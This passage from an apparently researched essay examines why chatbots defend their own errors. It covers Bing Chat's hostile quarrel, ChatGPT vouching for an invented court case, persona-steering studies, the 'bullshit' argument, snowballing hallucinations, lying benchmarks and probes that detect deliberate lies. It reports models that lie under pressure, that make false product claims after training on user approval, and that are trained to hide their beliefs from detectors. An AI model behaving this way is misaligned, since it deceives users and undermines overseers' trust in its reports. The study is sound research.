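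Another commenter pointed out that a model can process only a limited amount of text. If that limit is the last ten replies, the odds in favour of the polite character can't exceed 1,024 to 1. The rude character therefore always has a probability of at least 1 in 1,025 and will eventually produce a rude reply. If that character never writes A again after its first B, the chatbot stays rude. But with these numbers, after ten polite replies it would take about 2,000 more on average to get the first rude one, far more than the published Avatar exchange contains. The post's author accepted that the change is not inevitable.

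The screenshots are also weak evidence that a rude chatbot stays rude, because users post the most hostile exchanges and often stop there. Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of trickery but became civil again later in the same conversation.

Bing Chat could also admit it was wrong. In another conversation that Willison reprints, it claimed to remember the user's previous session, offered to recall it, and produced an empty box. When the user pointed this out, it agreed immediately, said it must have lost some of its memories, and asked for help. It said this made it feel "sad and scared". When the user explained that it could not remember anything between sessions, it accepted that too, and asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Willison thought the model had absorbed too much bad science fiction, not that it was having an existential crisis.

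This concession was as theatrical as the Avatar quarrel, and the two appeared within days of each other. Bing Chat seems to have argued in one character and given way in another, as the role-play account predicts. But the conversations were about different things, and Bing Chat may have conceded because an empty box is harder to explain away than the date on a user's phone.

### Measuring a model's character from the inside

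Any reply could be a line from some character, so the role-play account could be made to fit any reply after the fact. To avoid this, researchers need a way to identify the character without relying on the reply they are trying to explain. Lu and colleagues offer one in their study of the Assistant Axis.

The researchers wrote five instructions for each of the 275 roles and asked the model 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. They averaged the model's internal activity over its answers, separately for each role and for the ordinary Assistant. They then subtracted the average across the roles from the Assistant's average, which gave a direction in the model's activity. A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its usual character.

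When they repeated the analysis with 240 personality traits, the main difference ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. In two of the three models, "petty" was among the five traits least like the usual Assistant. "Petty" fairly describes Bing Chat during the quarrel, although they did not study that model.

The researchers also tested the direction on a version of Gemma without post-training. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the Assistant end made it less likely to describe itself with words such as "impatient" and "stubborn". The chatbot's usual character therefore seems to draw partly on calm, helpful people in the pre-training text.

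Lu and colleagues then tested whether this direction affects behaviour. Prompts that told a model to play a harmful character produced harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when they asked the same kinds of questions without the character. Pushing the model's activity towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much less common. They also developed a gentler method, *activation capping*, which steps in only when the activity moves too far from the usual character:

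h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model, v is the vector of length one that points towards the Assistant, and τ is the limit. The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activity along v. If this position is above the limit, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to the limit.

Capping several layers at once in two of the models reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without reducing the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is evidence for the role-play account, because it shows that researchers can change how a model behaves in character while leaving its knowledge largely intact.

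Another result from Lu and colleagues is less favourable to this view. They had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and examined what moved the tested model along the axis. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and less on where it was before.

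If disputes work the same way, a quarrel may have less momentum than the example with two characters suggests, and a chatbot should return to its usual character once the user asks for something practical. Bing Chat repeatedly offered to help its user with something else, but he never accepted, so the screenshots can't show whether it would have done so. The result doesn't rule out momentum, though, because a user's latest message depends on what came before. Someone who has just been called stubborn is likely to reply about that, so the newest message will be about the quarrel too.

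None of these experiments measured the defence of errors, so applying them to it remains an inference.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is more general. They survey evidence that post-training brings out and refines one of the many characters a model learned in pre-training. They note that assistants often seem to express frustration when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. Anthropic's announcement of this work, *Persona selection model*, describes human-like behaviour as the default and says the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. By this reasoning, a chatbot might be defensive because people often are, unless training has made its character less so.

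### Giving the same knowledge to a different character

If the role-play account is right, the same model, given the same evidence, should concede when playing one character and argue when playing another. A researcher could test this by keeping the model's wrong answer and the user's objection fixed and changing only the description of the character. If the model conceded equally often in every character, that would be evidence against the account.

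A positive result could be trivial, however. A model told to play a barrister who never gives up a point will probably argue, but that only shows that it can follow instructions. It would be more interesting if descriptions that never mention arguing, such as Microsoft's request for engaging replies, had the same effect. The test should also include questions that the model answers correctly, because otherwise a character who gives in to everyone would look open-minded.

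Shanahan and colleagues suggest another way to learn about the character, based on how a chatbot's false statements vary. If a model can't look anything up and its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, it may be playing an honest, knowledgeable person from 2018 when it names France as the champions. Such a model should give much the same answer each time it regenerates the reply, while a model that is making things up should give a range of answers.

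A model playing a deceptive character might also repeat itself, but its story should depend on what the listener already knows. In one hypothetical example, a chatbot is instructed to sell overpriced cars. It would mislead each buyer about whatever that buyer couldn't check, such as a car's age for one and its mileage for another. A researcher who played both buyers could expose the deception by comparing the chatbot's answers.

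When a chatbot is already defending an error, the researcher should regenerate its first answer rather than its latest one, because by the latest reply the transcript contains the false claim several times, and even an answer that began as a guess may look stable. Gemini 3's insistence on 2024 fits an honest character with old information. Here the role-play account adds little to the overconfidence view, since both explain the error by what the model learned in training. Bing Chat is a better case for the role-play account, because it had already written the correct date and its later replies were mostly about the user.

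### Whether the character has the motive

Describing the chatbot as a character may just move the bad motive from the model to the character. If the character wants to win the argument, and the user reads the character's words, it seems to matter little that the model has no such wish.

Shanahan and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that a chatbot can play a character who intends to deceive people without literally intending to do so itself. They add that once a chatbot can affect the world, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who acts for itself begins to look "a little moot".

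But the difference still affects what to expect from the chatbot next. According to *Simulators*, the network doesn't share its characters' goals and could just as readily generate their opponents. The characters can also disappear when the scene changes. A character that exists only in one quarrel has little effect outside it, and starting a new conversation should get rid of it. Microsoft's five-turn limit was therefore a sensible remedy for a character that developed during a conversation, but it would have done little about a model that tried to win every argument from the start.

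This reply is less convincing for chatbots whose developers have trained one character to appear in every conversation. If that training made the character defensive, starting a new conversation would not help. Shanahan and colleagues limit their analysis to models without such training and warn that the training may blur the distinction between the model and its characters. *Simulators* likewise deals mainly with models trained to predict text rather than to win people's approval. Marks and colleagues still compare the trained model to an actor or author, but they allow that the Assistant itself may have motives.

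It therefore matters whether a trained chatbot argues in its usual helpful character or only after drifting away from it. Bing Chat's insults look like drift, but ChatGPT's polite assurance to Schwartz does not. Lu and colleagues' method could help researchers tell which is happening, at least in models whose internal activity they can inspect. If the activity stayed near the Assistant end while the model defended an error, drift would be a poor explanation.

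## The view that the chatbot is indifferent to truth

Another view is that a chatbot defending an error is indifferent to whether what it says is true. On this view, it is neither hiding the truth, which would require it to represent the truth in some way, nor overconfident, which would require it to be mistaken about the facts.

This view comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished lying from what he called *bullshit* in a 1986 essay. A liar has to attend to the truth to hide it. *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0* (Robison-Greene, 2025) explains that honest people and liars therefore both recognise truth as the target. A bullshitter doesn't attend to it at all. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* gives the example of politicians, who lie when they want us to believe something they know is false, but bullshit when they just want to seem competent and may not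 even know whether what they say is false.

Frankfurt thought that bullshitters hide what they are up to. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about a paper of the same name, quotes him as saying that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". For example, a student who hasn't done the reading may say nothing false in a seminar, but he pretends to be discussing the book when he is only trying to get through the hour.

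Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, said in a declaration quoted by Judge Castel that ChatGPT was simply responding to prompts "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing". He was referring to its assurance that the Varghese case was real. The exchange is only weak evidence for his conclusion, though many users would draw it too. A system that had somehow learned that Varghese was a real case would have given much the same answer, and so would one that was covering up its invention.

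### The argument that ChatGPT produces bullshit

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made the general case in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. *Hard bullshit* is also intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, as with the unprepared student, while *soft bullshit* is not. Their example of the soft kind, taken from Frankfurt, is Fania Pascal telling her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She was presumably not trying to deceive him about how much she knew of such dogs.

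"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they reflect what its designers built it to do, which is to produce convincing, human-sounding text. Such a system will often be right, because a true sentence is often a likely way to continue a text. But human bullshitters are often right too, which is part of what makes them convincing.

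The argument that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth because it has no intentions also seems to apply to a rock. Hicks and his colleagues reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like claims about the world.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" is less certain that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. Developers select for certain behaviour in training, much as breeders select for traits in animals, and some philosophers think that a function acquired by selection can amount to something like an intention. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, it is in a sense trying to pass as someone with beliefs and an agenda. The paper acknowledges that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

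They also object to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations". The word suggests that a system that normally perceives the world has malfunctioned, but the same process produces its true and false statements. They think the word also leads developers to the wrong remedy. Giving a chatbot better sources would help if it were misperceiving the world, but a system that only produces convincing text would use them to sound more convincing.

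The recorded cases fit this prediction only in part, since a web search settled Gemini 3's dispute with Karpathy, though apparently not every user's.

A larger weakness is that the argument relies on describing ChatGPT as a system for predicting text. Post-training can also reward a model for correct answers, and the truth of an answer then affects what the model learns to write. This makes "indifferent" a less obvious description of the model, even though the reward doesn't make it care about truth.

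### Replies from other philosophers

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts part of the argument. She thinks a language model can bullshit, by answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that a model with suitable guardrails need not do so, and that the tendency varies with how the model works, just as it varies between people. On her definition, ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked the Varghese case looks like bullshit, because it had assessed nothing. It would be harder to accuse a chatbot of bullshitting if it had run a search and compared its answer with the results.

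In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Andrew Routledge (2025) rejects the label "bullshit" altogether. He argues that the bullshitter in Frankfurt's account pursues an ulterior motive without regard for truth, and that the concept doesn't apply without that motive. He compares the chatbot to someone rehearsing a play, who is also indifferent to whether the lines are true but is hardly bullshitting. This is a good objection to the claim that chatbots produce hard bullshit, but Hicks and his colleagues introduced soft bullshit to cover speech without such a motive, and whether that speech deserves the name is partly a dispute about a word.

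The KMWorld column *On Chat AI and BS* objects for a different reason, arguing that a language model can't disregard the truth because it was never able to take it into account. If that is right, the model is even further from lying than Frankfurt's bullshitter, but its statements are no more reliable.

Routledge's other objection is more useful for understanding defended errors. He points out that a compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. A language model can therefore track truth indirectly, with an accuracy that depends on its training.

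"Indifferent to truth" can mean having no stake in the truth or not responding to it. A compass has no stake in where north is, but its needle still responds when someone turns the case. The unprepared student's words, by contrast, might be the same whatever the book said. The argument of Hicks and his colleagues shows at most that a chatbot has no stake in the truth. It doesn't show that the chatbot's statements fail to respond to the truth, and whether they respond matters more to a user deciding whether to believe them.

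### Measuring indifference

*Machine Bullshit* turns a version of this second meaning into a number by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to represent as true. For each statement, the researchers record p, the probability the model gives to the statement being true when they ask it in a multiple-choice question. They call this the model's internal belief. They also record y, which is 1 if the model's reply claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The *Bullshit Index* is then

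BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false. The standard deviation of the beliefs is σ, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The correlation between belief and claim is r.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90 percent to five statements and 10 percent to five others. If it claims that the first five are true and the rest are false, r is 1 and the index is zero. If it claims the opposite, r is −1 and the index is still zero, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on his beliefs. If it calls four statements in each group true, the index is 1, because its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. If it calls all five likely statements and three of the unlikely ones true, the index is 0.5.

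The index measures how closely a chatbot's claims follow its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct, so an honest mistake counts as low indifference. If Gemini 3 gave a high probability to the year being 2024, insisting on 2024 would not raise its score.

The researchers tested two small Llama models in the role of a shop assistant, before and after RLHF (training on human feedback) aimed at user satisfaction. In each scenario a shopper could see the prices of three products and asked about a feature, such as whether a television had an OLED screen. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. For Llama-3-8b, the share of replies claiming that this product had the feature changed as follows:

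| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information was missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant made the claim most of the time, even when its own instructions contradicted it. The index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval about 0.22 to 0.36). The researchers compared the replies with the model's measured beliefs and found many more positive claims, even where the model assigned the feature a low probability. They conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

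The result assumes that the model's answer to the multiple-choice question reveals what the model represents, but that answer is itself output. The training also rewarded customer satisfaction in a shop setting, so the effect may differ in size in an ordinary chatbot.

Another result in *Machine Bullshit* is much less convincing. On a separate set of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, which would make them almost completely indifferent to truth. But in every scenario, the product or service had a stated weakness. A perfectly honest assistant would always acknowledge the weakness, and its index would then be undefined, because the formula needs some answers that acknowledge a weakness and some that don't. If the assistant slipped once or twice for some unrelated reason, it could score close to 1. The correlations printed beside these scores are also about ten times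 too large to match them, probably because of a misprint.

### Whether defending and conceding are the same act

If a chatbot is completely indifferent to truth, then whether it defends a claim or withdraws it, it is only adding a line that fits the conversation. Bing Chat's demand for an apology and Gemini 3's apology to Karpathy would then come from the same process. Neither would reveal a motive, so a user would have no more reason to be reassured by the apology than offended by the demand.

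This account fits some of the evidence well. It would explain why the models that Alnasser and colleagues tested so often apologised but kept their claim, because an apology is a natural reply to a complaint whether or not the model withdraws the claim. It also fits the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

If a model were completely indifferent to truth, it should give up a true answer as readily as a false one when the conversations are otherwise alike. In Kumaran and colleagues' test with even numbers, however, the model rejected most of the wrong answers the researchers had planted but seldom changed its own right answers. The format was the same, so the difference must have come largely from whether the answer was correct.

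Hicks and his colleagues could reply that the correct answer was just the more plausible text. If so, plausibility and truth can be hard to separate on easy questions. A system that abandons most of its wrong answers because they look implausible is more like the compass than the unprepared student. The indifference view is stronger on questions where a false answer looks as plausible as a true one, such as whether an obscure court case exists.

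Kumaran found that the probabilities models assign to their answers track correctness better than their stated confidence does. *Machine Bullshit* similarly found that a model's claims could move away from its measured beliefs. A chatbot may therefore be indifferent to truth in what it says even though the model still represents, at least partly, what is true.

If so, Frankfurt's student is the wrong comparison for some defended errors. The shop assistant had the product details in front of it, so it was more like a salesman who has read the specifications and promises the feature anyway. The salesman would score high on the index because his claims don't depend on the specifications. But he makes them to please the customer, so he has a motive, as bullshitters do in Frankfurt's own account. A high score therefore doesn't rule out a bad motive, and a defence may still reveal something about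 what the system's behaviour aims at.

ChatGPT's assurance to Schwartz that the Varghese case "does indeed exist" could fit either comparison. If the model gave the case a low probability of being real when it said this, it resembled the salesman. If nothing in the model distinguished Varghese from a real case, it was closer to the student who had not done the reading.

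## Does the chatbot have the right answer while it defends the wrong one?

A chatbot can defend an error deceitfully only if the right answer is available to it, so deceit is ruled out if the answer was unavailable. Finding that the answer was available would rule out simple ignorance, but it would not prove deceit. The chatbot may be overconfident and give the right answer too little weight, or it may be writing the lines of a character who does not know the answer. Both of these explanations are also possible when the right answer is unavailable.

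The right answer can be "available" in three ways. It may already be in the conversation, as when Bing Chat had given the correct date. The model may be able to produce it when someone asks differently. Or the model's internal activity may represent it while the model writes the false reply, which is closest to what people mean when they say a liar knows the truth. Most of the evidence concerns the second of these.

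### Models that reject their own false claims

The founding study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. Another listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one particular city to another, which was never possible. The last asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had.

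Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so every wrong answer in that set needed the same kind of false support. A model that said a prime number was not prime had to name false factors, and a model that claimed a route existed had to include a flight that wasn't on the list.

The researchers expected many errors because chatbots tend to answer before they explain. ChatGPT began its reply with "yes" or "no" 98 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96 percent of the time. But finding a route or testing whether a number is prime takes several steps, and theoretical work suggests that such models can't complete all the steps of a large enough problem while producing a single word. The first word is then partly a guess, and the explanation that follows has to fit it.

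ChatGPT got 60 percent of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83 percent wrong, and both models justified their wrong answers every time. Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim out of each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. On average, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The researchers call this *hallucination snowballing*, because an early mistake leads the model to make further false claims it would otherwise reject.

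For example, GPT-4 said that 10733 was not prime because it was 3 × 3577. That product is actually 10731. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 10733 was divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly said no. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and the digits of 10733 add up to 14.

The averages conceal large differences between the sets:

| Questions | ChatGPT's wrong answers | False claims it later rejected | GPT-4's wrong answers | False claims it later rejected |
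|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 of 500 | 396 (96.6%) | 442 of 500 | 417 (94.3%) |
| Prime numbers | 339 of 500 | 125 (36.9%) | 374 of 500 | 346 (92.5%) |
| Senators | 153 of 500 | 98 (64.1%) | 435 of 500 | 323 (74.3%) |

Zhang and colleagues report 68.6 percent for ChatGPT on the senator questions, but their own counts give 64.1 percent, which would lower its average from 67 percent to about 66.

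Nobody challenged the models' answers in this experiment, so the justifications don't count as defences of an error in the sense used here. But they resemble the part of a defence where a chatbot invents support for something it has already said.

### What a rejection in a new session shows

GPT-4 rejected a supporting claim, which is easier than answering the original question. Even if 3 does not divide 10733, some other number might. Being sure that 10733 is prime would require trying all 27 primes up to 103. GPT-4 may well have had no answer to whether 10733 is prime when it wrote "no".

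When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the average error rate fell to 9 percent for ChatGPT and 4 percent for GPT-4. Both systems could usually find the right answer if they worked through the problem first, but they had originally committed to an answer before doing so. This looks more like answering too soon than hiding an answer they already had. GPT-4 still made 58 errors, though, and in 55 of them it supported its wrong answer with a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

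The new session also removes the wrong answer from the text that the model continues, so the model has nothing to stay consistent with. A writer who misses a mistake in his own draft may spot it when someone shows him the sentence alone, but that doesn't mean he knew about it while writing. Likewise, the rejection shows that GPT-4 could recognise the claim as false, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had done so when it made the claim.

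*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers an explanation of snowballing that doesn't assume the model knows the right answer. It attributes snowballing to association, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the text makes related false continuations more likely. On this account, the words "10733 is not prime" make a factorisation likely to come next, so the model produces one.

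Another problem is that the right response to each false claim was "no", so a model that tended to say no would have done well without checking anything. Zhang and colleagues did not test the models on a matching set of true claims, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models recognised the false claims or just tended to say no. A model that rejects 87 percent of false claims can tell true from false quite well if it rejects only 10 percent of true claims, but if it rejects 80 percent of true claims, it is mostly just saying no.

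"No" is also a good guess when the question is whether one number is a factor of another. Only one whole number in 13 is divisible by 13, so someone who always answered no when asked whether a randomly chosen number was divisible by 13 would be right about 92 percent of the time. GPT-4's 92.5 percent on the prime numbers is therefore less impressive than it looks.

Some evidence suggests that the models don't have a general tendency to answer "no". ChatGPT accepted most of its own false factors, and in the published examples GPT-4 correctly confirmed that two senators had represented the states in question. But ChatGPT rejected nearly all of its false flights, and without true flights for comparison it is unclear how often it did so because it recognised the error.

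At least one of the senator examples is also weaker than it first appears. GPT-4 had said that John P. Hale graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended law school at the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately whether Pennsylvania was his alma mater, it said no and named Bowdoin. The second answer hardly contradicts the first, yet the researchers present it as a successful rejection of the earlier claim.

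The flight questions are probably the best evidence in the study, because the complete list of flights was in the text both times. GPT-4 wrote that a traveller could fly from city K to city G, although the list contained no such flight, and then said the flight didn't exist when asked about it alone. Missing information can't explain this error, just as it can't explain ChatGPT Voice's miscount of "seventeen".

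### Invented references

A study of references avoids the problem with "no" because it includes real references as well as invented ones. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models to list five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics. They searched the web for each exact title and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four experts each checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8 percent of its 1,000 titles and ChatGPT 59.6 percent. The worst of the six, a version of Meta's Llama 2, invented 76.7 percent.

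The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the reference existed and counted how often the model said yes. In the indirect method, they asked in three separate sessions who the authors were, then had the model compare the answers. They borrowed this second method from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. A model that has learned about a real paper should keep naming the same authors, while a model that made up the title also has to make up the authors and probably won't name the same ones each time.

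The methods generally worked for the larger models but worked poorly for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a real reference above an invented one, so 0.5 is again chance. For GPT-4, the indirect method, which asks about a reference's authors, scored 0.878, and the best of three direct wordings, which ask whether the reference exists, scored 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama model, the indirect method worked better than the direct one.

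Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can "know", in this sense, when it is inventing a reference. They suggest the problem may come less from what the model has learned than from how the software uses it to produce answers.

Consistent answers were not always true, however. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors every time. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. When an invention closely resembles something real, the chatbot can consistently give it the real thing's details.

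If ChatGPT handled court cases as it handled references, its accounts of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the case it vouched for, would probably have varied between new conversations. Its replies about the case did vary when Willison tested it later. Some details might still have stayed the same, because the invented ruling used the names of a real court and real judges.

So the model may well have had grounds for doubt. But much of the evidence for that doubt lies in the variation between answers, which a researcher sees by asking the same question several times. When ChatGPT told Schwartz that the case "does indeed exist", it was answering once, in a conversation that had probably already presented the case as real. Having grounds to doubt a case is also different from knowing that it is fake. A lawyer who vouched for a case he only vaguely remembered would be reckless, but he would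 not be lying in the way he would be if he remembered making it up.

### Snowballing in newer models

Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier. More recent work suggests that false claims still lead to more false claims, but it provides less evidence on whether the models could reject them.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined long factual answers from three families of openly available models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim straight after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For a model roughly 13 times its size, the figure was 1.71, although the larger model made fewer unsupported claims overall. Unsupported claims were still more common after other unsupported claims in answers that contained both kinds, so hard topics alone probably don't explain the pattern.

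Chakrabarti also measured how uncertain the models were about the next word. It rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then halved within one token (a word or piece of a word). The model's disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. A detector that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning also gave the unsupported claims directly after the first one scores 28 to 34 percent lower than the first.

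If this carries over to conversations, signs of doubt should be clearest when a model first makes an error and weaker by the time it defends that error. A check like the one on references might then work better on the first answer than on later ones. This is an extrapolation, since the preprint studied single replies with no user objecting. The stronger model used for comparison can also be wrong.

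*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on 460 science and programming questions, adding a short statement that was either true or contained a planted error, such as a misreported condition or an outdated theory. On average, the models' accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with the false statements than with the true ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 61.6 to 44.7 percent, so on some questions it could reach the right answer but didn't when given the false statement. Part of the gap may come from the true statements helping, though, because these figures don't compare false statements with no statement at all.

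The researchers also recorded whether each model accepted the planted error, worked around it or corrected it. Models fairly rarely corrected the error and then answered correctly. A right answer didn't prove that a model had noticed the error, because it could accept the false statement and still answer correctly. The errors were planted, so the results concern how easily a false statement misleads a model, not whether a model sticks to its own mistakes.

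Having the evidence available doesn't necessarily help either. In the conversations about pictures in *MM-Snowball* (2026), questions refer to an object that isn't in the picture, and later questions treat it as established. *MM-Snowball* describes a tendency for models to stay consistent with the earlier conversation rather than with the picture. GPT-4's invented flights are a similar case, because the model also had the list that refuted them.

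### Comparing what a model asserts with what it otherwise says

A more direct approach is to compare a model's answers about a fact with and without pressure to give a false one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with 1,500 examples. They asked each model a neutral question about the fact three times, and added two related questions for yes-or-no facts. They counted the answers as the model's belief only if they agreed. Otherwise, they recorded that the model had no belief, so it could not count as lying.

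They also gave the model a task in which saying something false would help, for example by making a press statement look better. A model counted as lying if what it wrote contradicted its belief, whether or not that belief was true. Like the Bullshit Index, this measure did not penalize honest mistakes.

By this measure, xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest.

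One of the six categories, "Doubling Down", tests whether a model that has already stated a falsehood will confirm it when asked. No category accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so doubling down does not seem to have been especially common or rare.

These results show that models can assert things they otherwise deny. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens when chatbots defend errors, because the examples contain an incentive to say something false, whereas Bing Chat's user and Karpathy were pushing their chatbots towards the truth.

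Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using questions meant to remove the pressure to lie, for example by taking it out of its role. Its reports agreed with their labels in 83.6 percent of cases, which they take as confirmation that the test identifies lies. This evidence is weaker than a human confession, because a model can report a lie after detecting from the transcript that its statement was false, even if it did not represent the statement as false when it wrote it.

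*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a stricter comparison that doesn't require a new session. One of its conditions for a knowing falsehood is that the context contains some pressure we would expect the model to give in to, given its training. The researcher removes only that pressure from the text. If the model then states the truth with high probability, the original statement counts as a knowing falsehood.

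A chatbot might be under pressure to defend an error because the false answer was its own. To test this, a researcher could keep the whole conversation but attribute the first answer to another system, as Kumaran and colleagues did in the experiment where the model stopped favouring that answer. If the chatbot then gave the right answer, the conversation must have contained enough evidence to reach it. But a chatbot that gives its own words too much weight would switch to the right answer in this test, and so would one that had been protecting itself. Researchers therefore can't fully separate misplaced confidence from deceit by changing the text and watching the reply, which is why they have tried to look inside the model.

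### Internal activity during false statements

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers and train a *probe*, a simple formula that uses them to estimate some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. If a probe could show that a model represented a statement as false while making it, that would be much better evidence of lying than anything in the transcript.

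It is hard to know what a probe has picked up. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They distinguish errors caused by a strong association from errors made without one. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. When asked where an obscure person was born, the model has little to recall and just names a plausible city.

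To tell these apart, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produced its answer. If the answer changed a lot, the model had been relying on what it associated with the name. When Llama 3 made errors that relied on such associations, its internal activity looked much like it did for correct answers. Standard detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 at telling these errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.86 and 0.93 for the other errors.

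This matters for the recorded cases because their errors are probably of different kinds. Gemini 3's insistence that the year was 2024 looks like recall of outdated information, so a probe might well have found nothing unusual, which would fit a sincere mistake. The Varghese case looks more like an answer based on little knowledge, and a probe might have shown that ChatGPT was not recalling a real case. That would show that the model was guessing, but not that it represented the case as fake.

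A probe's results can also change over a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 to separate true answers from false ones, then applied it at different points in conversations. In one, a role-play, a chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. At the start, the probe mostly classified true answers about chakras as true, but by the end it classified them as false. The model's own answers to those questions went from 77.8 percent correct to none correct, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

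In another conversation, two language models argued about whether they were conscious. Gemma's internal representations switched back and forth as it took each side in turn. They changed much less after stories that were clearly fiction. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-playing rather than a lasting change in the model's knowledge. They tested only a few conversations and did not establish whether these representations caused the answers.

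If the same thing happens in a quarrel about the date, whether the chatbot has the right answer may depend on when it is tested. The model might give the right year in a new session, even though its internal activity during the quarrel represented the wrong year as true. A test like Zhang and colleagues' would then suggest that the model had the right answer while it defended the wrong one, but a probe applied during the quarrel would suggest that it did not.

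Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, require in *Did you lie?* that a model know it is lying in the context where it lies. They found little evidence that many models trained to lie for earlier research held the beliefs they were supposed to be denying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to represent it as green, or might just have learned the response.

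They therefore trained 13 models that openly stated in their working text what they then denied in their replies. One treated the user as female and chose feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when the user asked, it denied having any information about their gender. Another type of model made up academic citations about AI safety and denied doing so. These models illustrate how the Varghese exchange would have looked if ChatGPT had been lying in the full sense, although the visible reply could have been the same.

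Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. On models prompted to lie, the detectors that used internal activity or the probabilities of answers typically had a balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. On models trained to lie, the same detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose lies were visible there. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

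Working text can also be evidence that a model is sincere. Gemini 3 doubted the correct date in its working text on Alice Blair's newsletter, and we wouldn't expect a system that was hiding the right date from its user to get it wrong in its own reasoning. This is only one conversation, and working text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but it is some evidence that Gemini 3 was mistaken rather than deceptive.

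### Measuring the moment of defence

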